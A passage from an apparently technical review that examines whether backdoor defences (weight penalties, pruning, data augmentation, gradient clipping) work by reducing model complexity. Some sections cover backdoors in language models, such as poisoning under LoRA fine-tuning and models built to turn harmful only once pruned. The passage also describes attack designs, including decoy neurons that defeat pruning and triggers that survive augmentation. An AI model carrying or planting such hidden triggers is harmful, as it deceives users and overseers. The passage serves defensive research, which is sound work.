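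Zhu and colleagues' experiments showed that LoRA doesn't make a model immune to data poisoning. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned all of their open models with a memory-saving version of LoRA at rank 16, and many still learned harmful behavior from 100 or fewer examples.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

A parameter count is set before training, so it doesn't reflect how much of the model the real task uses, how strong the penalty is or how long training lasts. Early stopping, for example, may have kept Kühlem and colleagues' largest health insurance network from using its extra parameters. In a fine-tuned language model, it is also unclear which parameters to count, because LoRA may train only a few million for a model with 8 billion.

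Size also comes bundled with other differences. ResNet50, for example, was both more vulnerable than ResNet18 and better at the real task.

Extra parameters can weaken a model's regularization even when they don't let it represent any new rules. Suppose a ridge classifier receives every pixel twice. It has twice as many weights but can represent exactly the same rules, since only the sum of each pair of weights affects the score. However, a weight of v on one pixel adds λv² to the penalty, while splitting it equally between the two copies adds only 2 · λ(v/2)² = λv²/2. Doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the effective penalty.

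In the earlier example with one trigger pixel and 150 poisoned images, this is enough to determine whether the attack succeeds. At λ = 200, a triggered image scores −0.14 and keeps its true label. With every pixel duplicated and λ unchanged, it scores +0.20 and gets the attacker's label. Raising λ to 400 restores the original classifier exactly, even though the extra parameters remain.

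## Does pruning remove backdoors by making the network smaller?

Pruning deletes neurons or individual weights from a neural network. Developers mostly use it to reduce the computation a network needs, but it can also remove backdoors, and Cinà and colleagues list it among the defences that reduce complexity. However, pruning doesn't seem to remove backdoors by making the network smaller. The most effective methods delete no more than about a tenth of the neurons, and deleting a larger number of other neurons can leave the backdoor working.

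Only a victim who trains the network can use a weight penalty. Pruning usually edits a trained network, so it can also help a victim who got the network from the attacker.

### Deleting inactive neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from an observation in *BadNets* that triggers activate neurons that clean inputs leave idle. They concluded that the backdoor lives in spare capacity, and that a defender could delete the idle neurons at little cost. Their defence has three steps:

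1. Run N clean inputs through the network and compute each neuron's average activity, aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ), where hⱼ(xᵢ) is the output of neuron j for input xᵢ. They did this only for the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neurons with the lowest aⱼ one at a time, and stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The defence was tested on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces, and its trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit. The third recognised road signs, and a Post-it note made it give a wrong answer, though not a particular one. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

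| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Road signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

After both pruning and fine-tuning, clean accuracy stayed at 97.8% for faces, fell from 99.0% to 98.8% for digits and rose from 84.9% to 87.3% for road signs. Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove the backdoor because a neuron that is idle on clean inputs receives no gradient from them, so its weights don't change.

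The backdoors kept working until pruning had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Most of the neurons deleted before that point were inactive on triggered inputs too, so removing them made no difference. Making the layer smaller therefore didn't disable the backdoors until pruning reached the neurons they used.

In later tests, much of Fine-Pruning's effect came from retraining on clean data. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) tested Fine-Pruning against six attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 clean images, the success rate of every attack was below 7% after Fine-Pruning and below 5% after fine-tuning without pruning. With only 50 clean images, an attack that blends a random pattern into the whole image still succeeded almost 100% of the time after either defence.

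### A small layer can hold both tasks

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats pruning alone. The attacker first trains a clean network, deletes its idle neurons, and retrains the smaller network on poisoned data, which forces the real task and the backdoor to share the same neurons. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back and lowers their biases (the constants added to their inputs) so that they stay idle on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will delete these restored neurons before the ones that carry the backdoor.

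The resulting networks were about as accurate as the original backdoored ones, with attack success rates of 99.8% for faces, 78% for digits and 90% for road signs. In the digit and road-sign networks, both tasks together used only 3% to 15% of the last convolutional layer's neurons. When the defender pruned the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor failed. For digits, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

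The attacker trained the network on poisoned data with most of one layer missing, and it still learned both the real task and the backdoor. This is strong evidence that a smaller network can learn a backdoor. However, only one layer was small, and the network had already learned the real task from clean data. A network that was small throughout and had to learn both tasks from scratch might do worse.

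Pruning followed by fine-tuning still lowered attack success to 0% for faces and digits and 37% for road signs. Liu and colleagues explain that pruning removes only the decoy neurons here, and that fine-tuning then repairs the neurons the two tasks share. If so, fine-tuning alone should have worked equally well, but it left attack success at 52% on the digit network. Either pruning deleted more than decoys, or fine-tuning results vary a lot between runs.

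### Deleting sensitive neurons

Inactivity on clean data is only one possible sign of a backdoor neuron. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used nearly the opposite rule, deleting neurons with unusually high peak activity. This lowered attack success from 82% to 48% and clean accuracy by 1.7%. Later methods choose which neurons to prune by their sensitivity instead.

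Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, changes each neuron's weights and bias by up to a fixed proportion ε, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks made more mistakes than clean ones, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's label, although no image carried the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that are normally inactive but can be activated by a small change.

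To decide which neurons to delete, they multiply each neuron's weights by a mask between 0 and 1. They then choose the masks m that minimise

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here L is the loss on clean images, w the weights and b the biases. The maximum is over all disturbances δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second tends to lower the masks of neurons whose disturbance could raise the loss. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2, and didn't retrain any weights.

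With 500 clean images, this pruning lowered the success rates of all six attacks from 93–100% to 4% or less, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Against the blended pattern, it deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or 4.8%.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no images at all. They reason that a channel (the output of one convolutional filter) that detects a small trigger must react strongly to small changes in the image. How strongly channel k can react is at most

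σₖ · (product of the largest stretch factors of the earlier layers)

where σₖ is the most that the channel's own weights can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the second factor, so only σₖ needs comparing. The rule is to delete channel k if

σₖ > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σₖ within the layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs.

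This rule can't delete many channels, because at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 10% of a layer's channels for u = 3 and 3.8% for u = 5. Yet average attack success fell from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by about one point or less.

Channel-Lipschitz pruning comes closest to reducing complexity in the sense of sharpness, because it removes the channels that amplify changes most. But it doesn't limit the sharpness of the network as a whole, because it only removes channels that stand out from others in their layer. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten makes the layer ten times as sharp, but σₖ, μ and s also grow tenfold, so the rule deletes the same channels.

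### The choice of neurons matters more than the number

If pruning removed backdoors by making the network smaller, deleting the same number of neurons at random should work about as well as deleting selected ones. Researchers have rarely made that comparison, but Wu and Wang's tuning experiments come close. They varied ε and the number of steps used to search for the worst disturbance, so their method deleted different sets of neurons from a network with the blended-pattern backdoor.

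| ε | Search steps | Neurons deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

Deleting 296 neurons left a backdoor that worked almost a third of the time, while deleting a better-chosen set of 233 nearly eliminated it. Wu and Wang suggest that a long search with a large ε makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the method can no longer distinguish the backdoor neurons from the others.

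The effect of pruning also depends on which layer is pruned. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with a square trigger, deleting 2 of the 48 convolutional neurons cut attack success from almost 100% to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. Deleting 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%. Wu and Wang think early layers detect simple triggers, which would explain the difference.

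A random choice would be very unlikely to find those two convolutional neurons. There are 1,128 possible pairs among 48, and a defender would have to delete 34 neurons for an even chance of including both. (This assumes that the backdoor depends on exactly those two, which the experiment doesn't prove.)

Wu and Wang also chose masks without the disturbance, using only the loss on clean images. Attack success again became low once they deleted more than 5% of the neurons, but this time clean accuracy dropped sharply. Clean images alone therefore ranked the neurons only roughly, mixing useful ones with backdoor ones. A third method, from *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), also needed to delete few neurons. Deleting 48 from a ResNet-18, about 1% of the total, cut the success of a patch attack from 100% to 0.5%.

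Deleting more channels can even raise an attack's success rate. When Zheng and colleagues lowered u towards zero, so that their rule deleted roughly every channel above its layer's average, some attacks went back to succeeding 100% of the time. By then the networks were badly damaged and probably gave the same answer to almost every input.

A linear classifier shows why the choice matters. Suppose 100 bright pixels in an image of a 1 each have a weight of −0.01, so the image scores −1. If the nine trigger pixels each have a weight of +0.25, adding the trigger raises the score to +1.25, and the image gets the attacker's label.

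| Weights deleted | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1.25 |
| The 9 patch weights | −1 | −1 |
| 9 at random (average) | −0.92 | +1.15 |
| Half at random (average) | −0.50 | +0.63 |
| The 100 smallest | 0 | +2.25 |

Deleting weights at random shrinks the scores for the real task and the backdoor in the same proportion, so on average the network's answers don't change, with or without the trigger. Deleting the smallest weights destroys performance on the real task but leaves the backdoor intact, because the real task relies on many small weights and the trigger relies on a few large ones.

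### Backdoors that outlast the real task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found something similar in real networks in *Quarantine*. They trained on data that was 1% poisoned and deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero. They then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained again on the same data. Repeating this cycle about 34 times leaves 0.05% of the weights.

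When less than 90% of the weights were pruned, clean accuracy and attack success both stayed close to those of the full network. Beyond 99%, the two diverged. One residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 94.5% but a clean accuracy of 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. If the backdoor needed more capacity than the real task, attack success should have fallen before clean accuracy.

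These two figures alone don't prove that a working backdoor survived, because a network that gave the attacker's label to every image would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. But Chen and colleagues searched the sparse network for the smallest pattern that would produce the attacker's label. In a test with a coloured trigger of 25 pixels, the search found a pattern of about 30 pixels in the sparse network and about 79 in the full network. A network that always gave the attacker's label wouldn't need a pattern at all, so the sparse network probably responded to the trigger.

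Deleting the smallest weights produced such a network, whether gradually or all at once, as the linear example would suggest, but deleting weights at random never did. This comparison shows that the backdoor depends on particular weights. It doesn't show that random deletion is a useful defence, because a defender also needs the network to keep performing its real task.

The *Quarantine* experiment limits the network's size during training, since the network retrains on poisoned data after every round of deletion. The attack that Liu and colleagues designed to defeat pruning used on its own also limits size during training. In both cases, the backdoor survived training in a much smaller network. Cinà and colleagues found that a weight penalty during training weakened backdoors, but such a penalty is nearly the opposite constraint to sparsity. In the linear example, the nine weights on the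 trigger patch are 8% of the weights but make up 98% of the sum of squares. A penalty on squared weights therefore mostly affects those nine, while deleting the smallest weights leaves them in place.

Chen and colleagues object that earlier pruning defences used clean data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of retraining. This objection applies to Fine-Pruning, but it is weaker against Wu and Wang, who used clean images only to choose which neurons to delete. It doesn't apply to channel-Lipschitz pruning, which uses no data, and that method's success suggests that deleting the right channels can be enough to remove a backdoor.

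### Comparing the methods

In tests by Zheng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 39% after Fine-Pruning, 18% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 2.8% after their own method. The Adversarial Neuron Pruning results need checking, because for three of the seven attacks both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate match those of an unrelated defence to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, though the ranking of the three methods may still be right.

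Results for Fine-Pruning also differ greatly between papers. Against an attack that leaves the labels correct, it reduced attack success to 3% in Wu and Wang's tests but only to 93% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, although both teams used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. A single benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how well this defence would work elsewhere.

Researchers still use both older methods as baselines. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies them to models that answer questions about images. Its version of Fine-Pruning deletes between 10% and 95% of neurons, as many as it can while keeping the model within 2.5% of its clean performance. This is a sensible way to limit damage to the real task, but it doesn't show where the backdoor is.

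*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests the first stage of Fine-Pruning, without retraining, against an attack that keeps the labels correct. The targets are spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning stopped after clean accuracy had fallen by four points, and in three settings attack success hadn't changed. The largest drops in the other settings were 25 and 28 points, but they varied widely between runs. According to the paper, the network learns the trigger in neurons that it also uses for clean inputs, so there are no idle backdoor neurons to prune. Liu and colleagues had to create that overlap deliberately, but here it seems to have arisen from poisoned data alone.

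### Pruning language models

Researchers often delete larger parts from language models, such as attention heads, which move information between words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which heads to delete, including a randomised one. Choosing by gradients worked best against grammatical triggers, but two other methods, one using reinforcement learning and the other Bayesian uncertainty, did better against triggers based on writing style. The randomised method wasn't the best against either type.

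*ToxScreen* (2026) tests the idea that a backdoor occupies fewer parts of a model than the model's general abilities do. It compares five kinds of pruning, one of them random, and measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, deleting half of the attention heads lowered the success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their original MMLU scores, which the paper counts as support for the idea.

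That figure understates the damage to the models. Guessing on a four-choice test gives 0.25, and the scores fell from 0.58 to between 0.43 and 0.45, so the models lost about 40% or more of their advantage over guessing. At the same level of pruning, the success rate of a second backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the output, fell from 46% to 26%, while MMLU fell to about 0.44. The backdoor's success rate and the MMLU advantage over guessing both fell by a little over 40%, so pruning weakened this backdoor about as much as it weakened performance on MMLU.

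When pruning removed 90% of the network, the sentiment attack's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, and MMLU accuracy fell to chance. A model this damaged might produce the attacker's sentiment with or without the trigger, so the resemblance to the *Quarantine* result may be misleading.

Switching off parts one at a time gives better evidence that location matters. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) forced single attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to spread their attention evenly over the text. Doing this to one head in certain layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. The model kept all its parameters, so the drop must have come from the loss of that head's function, not from a smaller size.

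The part of a network that controls a backdoor can be hard to find. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identifies MLP modules, not attention heads, as most important to the backdoors it studied. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model switch to French, and warns that a feature can score highly on measures of responsibility for the backdoor only because it helps produce French. Changing such a feature may not control the backdoor, so a defender has to test each candidate by changing it and checking the effect on the backdoor.

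An attacker can also exploit pruning. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates language models that behave normally until the user prunes them, then behave harmfully. The attacker estimates which weights common pruning methods will delete, then uses those weights to suppress the harmful behavior. The attack worked across five models and three pruning methods, so a user who prunes a downloaded model to save computing costs could activate the behavior without knowing it was there.

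## Does data augmentation work by limiting what the model can fit?

Developers use data augmentation, such as training on cropped, flipped or blended images, mainly to make models more accurate, but some versions also weaken backdoors. They seem to do this by hiding the trigger in some training images or by pairing it with labels the attacker didn't choose. Augmentation does much less against triggers that survive the alterations. Cinà and colleagues class it as a defence that reduces complexity, but the experiments mostly don't fit that description.

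### Two ways of mixing images

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. If m is the share of the first image, then

new image = m · (first image) + (1 − m) · (second image)

and the new label follows the same formula. Suppose the attacker has put a white patch, with a brightness of 1, on a picture of a truck. The second picture is a deer with a brightness of 0.5 in the same place, and m is 0.6. The patch then has a brightness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the label is 60% truck and 40% deer. The patch is fainter, and its label has weakened in step with it.

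CutMix cuts a box out of one image, pastes it into the same place in another, and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 16 by 16 box covers a quarter. Suppose a truck image carries the trigger patch. If a box from a deer image is pasted onto it, the label becomes 75% truck and 25% deer, and the patch is either covered or left at full brightness. If a box from the truck image is pasted onto the deer image instead, the box may include the patch. The resulting image then contains the full trigger, but its label is 75% deer.

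For a linear regression, mixup changes almost nothing. Let rᵢ be the error on image i, so that the error on a blend is m·rᵢ + (1 − m)·rⱼ. If m is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average squared error over random pairs is

(2/3) · (average of r²) + (1/3) · (average of r)²

The constant b lets the regression bring the average error to zero, so the weights that were best for the original images, including those on the trigger, are still best for the blends. A weight penalty would count one and a half times as much as before, because the main term has shrunk by a third. This is a small change compared with the hundredfold or larger increases in λ that Cinà and colleagues tested.

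CutMix breaks the match between the trigger's strength and its label. Suppose m is again equally likely to take any value, and the box's centre is equally likely to fall anywhere in the image. The pasted box then covers a corner pixel one time in eight and a middle pixel half the time. When a corner pixel from the triggered image appears in a mixed image, it has full brightness, but the triggered image supplies only about 54% of the label on average.

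### What mixing did to a patch

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on training images from one class and left the labels correct. Then they added the patch to test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the patched class. They patched either all 5,000 training images in the class (10% of the training set) or 500 of them (1%). The results are averages over four runs.

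| Training | Attack success, p = 10% | Clean accuracy, p = 10% | Attack success, p = 1% | Clean accuracy, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix helped a lot in both settings, but the attack still worked on a quarter or a third of images, which is a serious problem. Mixup had no effect at the higher poison fraction and helped somewhat at the lower one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup fails because the network can still associate the patch with the class, whereas CutMix may cut the patch apart.

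The paper's headline gain of 9 points in clean accuracy seems to come from CutMix repairing damage done by the poisoning, rather than improving a network that already worked well. When every training image of a truck has a patch, a network can learn the patch instead of the truck, and then it fails on trucks without one. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that is 94% accurate and loses one class entirely would fall to about 85%, which is the figure in the table. At a poison fraction of 1%, where many training images of trucks had no patch, CutMix added only one point.

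### Altering the training images or the test images

A defender can also alter images just before the trained model classifies them. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that backdoors are sensitive to differences between the trigger in training and the trigger at test time, and proposed flipping or shrinking every test image. Flipping or shrinking the images doesn't change the model, so any protection it gives can't come from a simpler model.

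Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, combined the two approaches. Their defender has a backdoored model and 10,000 clean images. They searched 71 image transformations for ones that weakened backdoors without ruining accuracy, and kept six, including distortions, median filters and random shifts. The defender fine-tunes the model for five epochs on clean images altered with all six transformations, then applies three of the six to every test image.

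For three of the attacks, Qiu and colleagues also tested each stage alone. Each cell lists attack success, then clean accuracy. For the column on test images alone, they applied all six transformations.

| Trigger | No defence | Test images only | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-invisible change to the image, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% / 90.0% | 42.0% / 61.0% | 39.0% / 78.5% | 18.0% / 81.0% |
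| Small corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 89.5% | 13.5% / 64.5% | 11.0% / 80.0% | 8.0% / 82.5% |
| Watermark, celebrity faces | 100% / 96.0% | 36.0% / 40.0% | 0% / 90.0% | 1.0% / 91.0% |

Altering only the test images lowered accuracy far too much, because the model had not been trained on such distorted images. Fine-tuning alone preserved accuracy better, but a square trigger on the face data still worked 100% of the time. Using both stages reduced that attack's success rate to 1.5%. Across all eight attacks in the study, the full defence cut average attack success from 95.4% to 5.3%, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%, nearly doubling the number of mistakes.

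The fine-tuning result is weak evidence about augmentation itself, because we don't know how much the six transformations added at this stage. The fine-tuning images contained no triggers for them to damage. Truong and colleagues found that training on clean images can weaken a backdoor without any distortion, and none of the five rival defences in the comparison was plain fine-tuning on unaltered images.

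### Smoothness, damage or dilution?

The theory of mixup gives the most precise version of the idea that augmentation limits what a model can fit. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) prove that training with mixup approximately minimises an upper bound on the loss under small adversarial changes to the input, and that it acts as a form of regularisation that adapts to the data. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes this as controlling Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. On this account, augmentation penalises sharp changes in the output, and a backdoor fails because the trigger changes the image too little to alter the model's answer.

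The damage explanation is that augmentation covers, moves or distorts the trigger, so the network either doesn't learn it or doesn't recognise it later. The dilution explanation is that the trigger still appears in training but with many different labels, so it no longer reliably predicts the attacker's class. The three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Small patch | Overlay on the whole image | Trigger that survives cropping |
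|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | weaker if the patch is short in the sense of ‖δ‖ | same as a patch of equal length | no special advantage |
| Damage | weaker if the alteration covers or moves it | cropping and pasting do little, but blurring may work | little or no effect |
| Dilution | weaker if the patch appears with other labels | also weaker | also weaker |

Smoothness explains the patch results poorly. Mixup is the method backed by proofs, yet in the harder setting it left the attack's success rate at 100%, while CutMix reduced it to 36%. The ranking reversed when Borgnia and colleagues tested a targeted attack on single images, without a trigger. Mixup cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, and CutMix only to 75%. Smoothing may well make it hard for a network to classify one image differently from all its neighbours, but a backdoor doesn't need such an exception. A network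 can meet mixup's training objective with a smooth rule that raises the score for "truck" in proportion to the brightness of the patch.

The damage explanation does better, especially for test images. Qiu and colleagues compared their defence with two simple alterations of the test image, flipping it left to right and shrinking it slightly before padding it back to size:

| Trigger | No defence | Flipped | Shrunk and padded |
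|---|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Square, faces | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Watermark, faces | 100% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| Small corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

As the damage explanation predicts, moving the trigger nearly always broke the attack when it was a square but mostly didn't when it was a watermark. The exception is the trigger in the last row, which was also small and in a corner. Its attackers had optimised it with techniques for fooling image classifiers, so it may have had some effect on the network wherever it was.

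Damaging the trigger during training has a less straightforward effect. If the victim randomly crops and flips poisoned images, the trigger appears in many positions, and the network may learn to recognise it in all of them. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* proposes that attackers transform their poisoned images to produce this effect. Such learning may explain why Granziol found that random cropping and flipping didn't stop backdoors unless training also penalised the input gradient.

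### Evidence for dilution

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing dilution separately in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, which presents a defence for semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. They poisoned 0.2% of the data, using only unlabelled images. The network predicts labels for unlabelled images and trains on those predictions, under heavy augmentation. On CIFAR-10, a standard patch attack succeeded only 13.4% of the time, while a faint mosaic repeated over the whole image succeeded 93.8%.

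Wang and colleagues then mixed each unlabelled image with a clean labelled one, always giving the clean image the larger share. The mosaic stayed visible in the blends. They also tested blurring, which removes fine detail such as the mosaic.

| Defence against the mosaic | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
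| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Mixing only | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
| Blurring only | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |

Mixing worked even though it left the trigger in place, so damage to the trigger can't be the whole explanation. It worked less well with 100 classes than with 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that when there are many classes, the trigger still appears far more often with the attacker's class than with any other single class.

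The uneven shares probably matter. If m is uniform but the clean image always gets the larger share, squared errors on labelled images have seven times the weight of those on unlabelled ones in the linear calculation. This is close to lowering β, the weight of the poisoned examples on the backdoor learning curve. Ordinary mixup doesn't have this effect because it treats both images alike, which would help explain why it failed for Borgnia and colleagues.

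Part of the benefit may also have come from the training schedule. In the full defence, the network first learns from the labelled images and from guesses about which classes the unlabelled images don't belong to. A second stage introduces the blends and gradually adds ordinary training on guessed labels. According to Wang and colleagues, attack success in semi-supervised learning usually rises sharply in the first 5,000 training steps. If the mixing-only runs skipped the first stage but kept the gradual schedule of the second, the network also trained less on unblended poisoned images when it was most vulnerable.

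CutMix combines damage with dilution, and its results don't separate the two effects. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) uses a version of CutMix for networks trained on unlabeled images, and compares pasting pieces of other images with pasting black boxes or random noise. According to the paper, the pasted pieces force the network to use the whole image instead of a small region. A black box hides a patch as often as a piece of another image does, so damage alone wouldn't give the pieces an advantage. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) also found low attack success with this method in the same kind of training, at poison fractions of 0.5% and 1%.

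A cleaner experiment would run CutMix with boxes that never touch the trigger, and compare it with boxes that always cover the trigger but leave the label unchanged. This would be easy to set up because the experimenter knows where the trigger is.

### Why better accuracy is awkward for the capacity account

Data augmentation seems to do more to weaken backdoors than reduce the network's capacity. When Borgnia and colleagues patched every training image in one class, the network trained with CutMix learned the class properly but only partly learned the patch. The network trained without CutMix learned the patch but did not learn the class properly. If augmentation only reduced capacity, it should have impaired learning of the class first, because recognising a truck from any angle is much harder than recognising a fixed patch of 16 pixels.

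The capacity account could explain the one-point gain at a poison fraction of 1%, because regularisation often improves accuracy on new images by preventing overfitting. It explains the nine-point gain poorly, because mixup also regularises and brought no gain there. A simpler explanation is that CutMix sometimes hides the patch. Even if it covered a corner patch only one time in eight, the network would train on over 600 truck pictures without the patch in each pass through the data, and would have to learn what they had in common. CutMix therefore gives the network more to fit, because the network has to recognise objects from partial views.

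Lower accuracy under augmentation isn't good evidence for reduced capacity either. Blurring lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points on CIFAR-100, but Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop from their blur to lost detail in the images. A larger network would be missing the same detail.

### Triggers that survive

Recent tests suggest that an attacker who expects augmentation can often plan for it. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two augmentation defences on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of tiles, using CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

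| Trigger | No defence | CutMix | Shrunk and padded test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 84.7% | 70.6% | 51.3% |
| Transformation of the whole image | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Trigger meant for physical objects | 89.4% | 64.9% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the test images worked well only against the ordinary patch trigger. It had no effect on the trigger that was a transformation, and almost none on the trigger meant for the physical world, where distance and angle vary. This again fits the explanation that shrinking works by damaging the trigger.

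CutMix was much less effective here than in Borgnia and colleagues' experiments, probably because it was used to repair a network that had already learned the backdoor. If the repair used clean images, CutMix had no triggers to cut up or relabel. The networks and attacks also differ, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A Robust Attack*, report an image trigger that withstands alterations such as rotation and cropping. In speech recognition, standard audio augmentation during fine-tuning only slightly lowered the success of the attack in *GhostWord* (2026). That augmentation altered the poisoned recordings but kept the attacker's transcripts, so, unlike CutMix, it did not dilute the poison.

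Adding new examples could also dilute the poison if few of them carry a working trigger. But attackers may plan for this too. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on training sets that combine original images with images from a generative model.

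## Does limiting gradients stop poisoned examples from taking hold?

A gradient measures how fast a model's loss changes as its weights or its input change. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to determine which direction to move them. The gradient with respect to the input measures how sensitive the loss is to each pixel of an image. Researchers have tried to stop backdoors by limiting one or the other. Both kinds of limit can stop some attacks, but they usually lower accuracy considerably, and some triggers still work under limits that badly damage the model's performance on its real task.

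If a logistic classifier gives probability q to the wrong label for a training image x, the gradient has length q‖x‖ with respect to the weights w and q‖w‖ with respect to the image. Capping q‖x‖ limits how far one image can move the weights in a training step. Penalising q‖w‖ favours small weights, but it also favours high confidence in the given label, because that brings q close to zero.

### One step of private training

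The usual way to limit weight gradients comes from privacy research. A training method is differentially private if changing one training example barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. The parameter ε sets the limit, which is a factor of e^ε (apart from a small allowance for failures), so a small ε means strong privacy. The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways:

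1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a fixed clipping norm.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise to every weight's total, and divides by the batch size. The noise's standard deviation is the clipping norm times a number called the noise multiplier.

Suppose a batch has 90 clean images, whose gradients have length 1 and all point along the real task, and 10 poisoned images, whose gradients have length 8 and all point along the trigger. The clipping norm and the noise multiplier are both 1.

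| | Real task | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient without clipping | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average gradient with clipping | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Typical noise on one weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Clipping helps here only because the poisoned gradients are longer than the clean ones. If the poisoned gradients also had length 1, the trigger's average would be 0.10 with or without clipping. When a logistic classifier starts from zero weights, q is one half for every image, so mislabelled images don't produce longer gradients than correctly labelled images of the same brightness. Clipping should therefore reduce the poison's influence more once the model has learned the real task, because its clean gradients are then small.

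The noise protects against poisoned images only when they are rare. For example, training for 50 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 100 takes 25,000 steps. The noise on one weight adds up to only about 1.6, because the random pushes partly cancel. A single poisoned image pushes the weight by 0.01 once per epoch, for a total of 0.5, which the noise hides. With 500 poisoned images, there is about one in every batch, and their pushes could add up to 250.

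The noise also affects every weight. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.01 on each has a total length of 10, while the useful gradient has a length of 0.9. This is why private training usually lowers accuracy.

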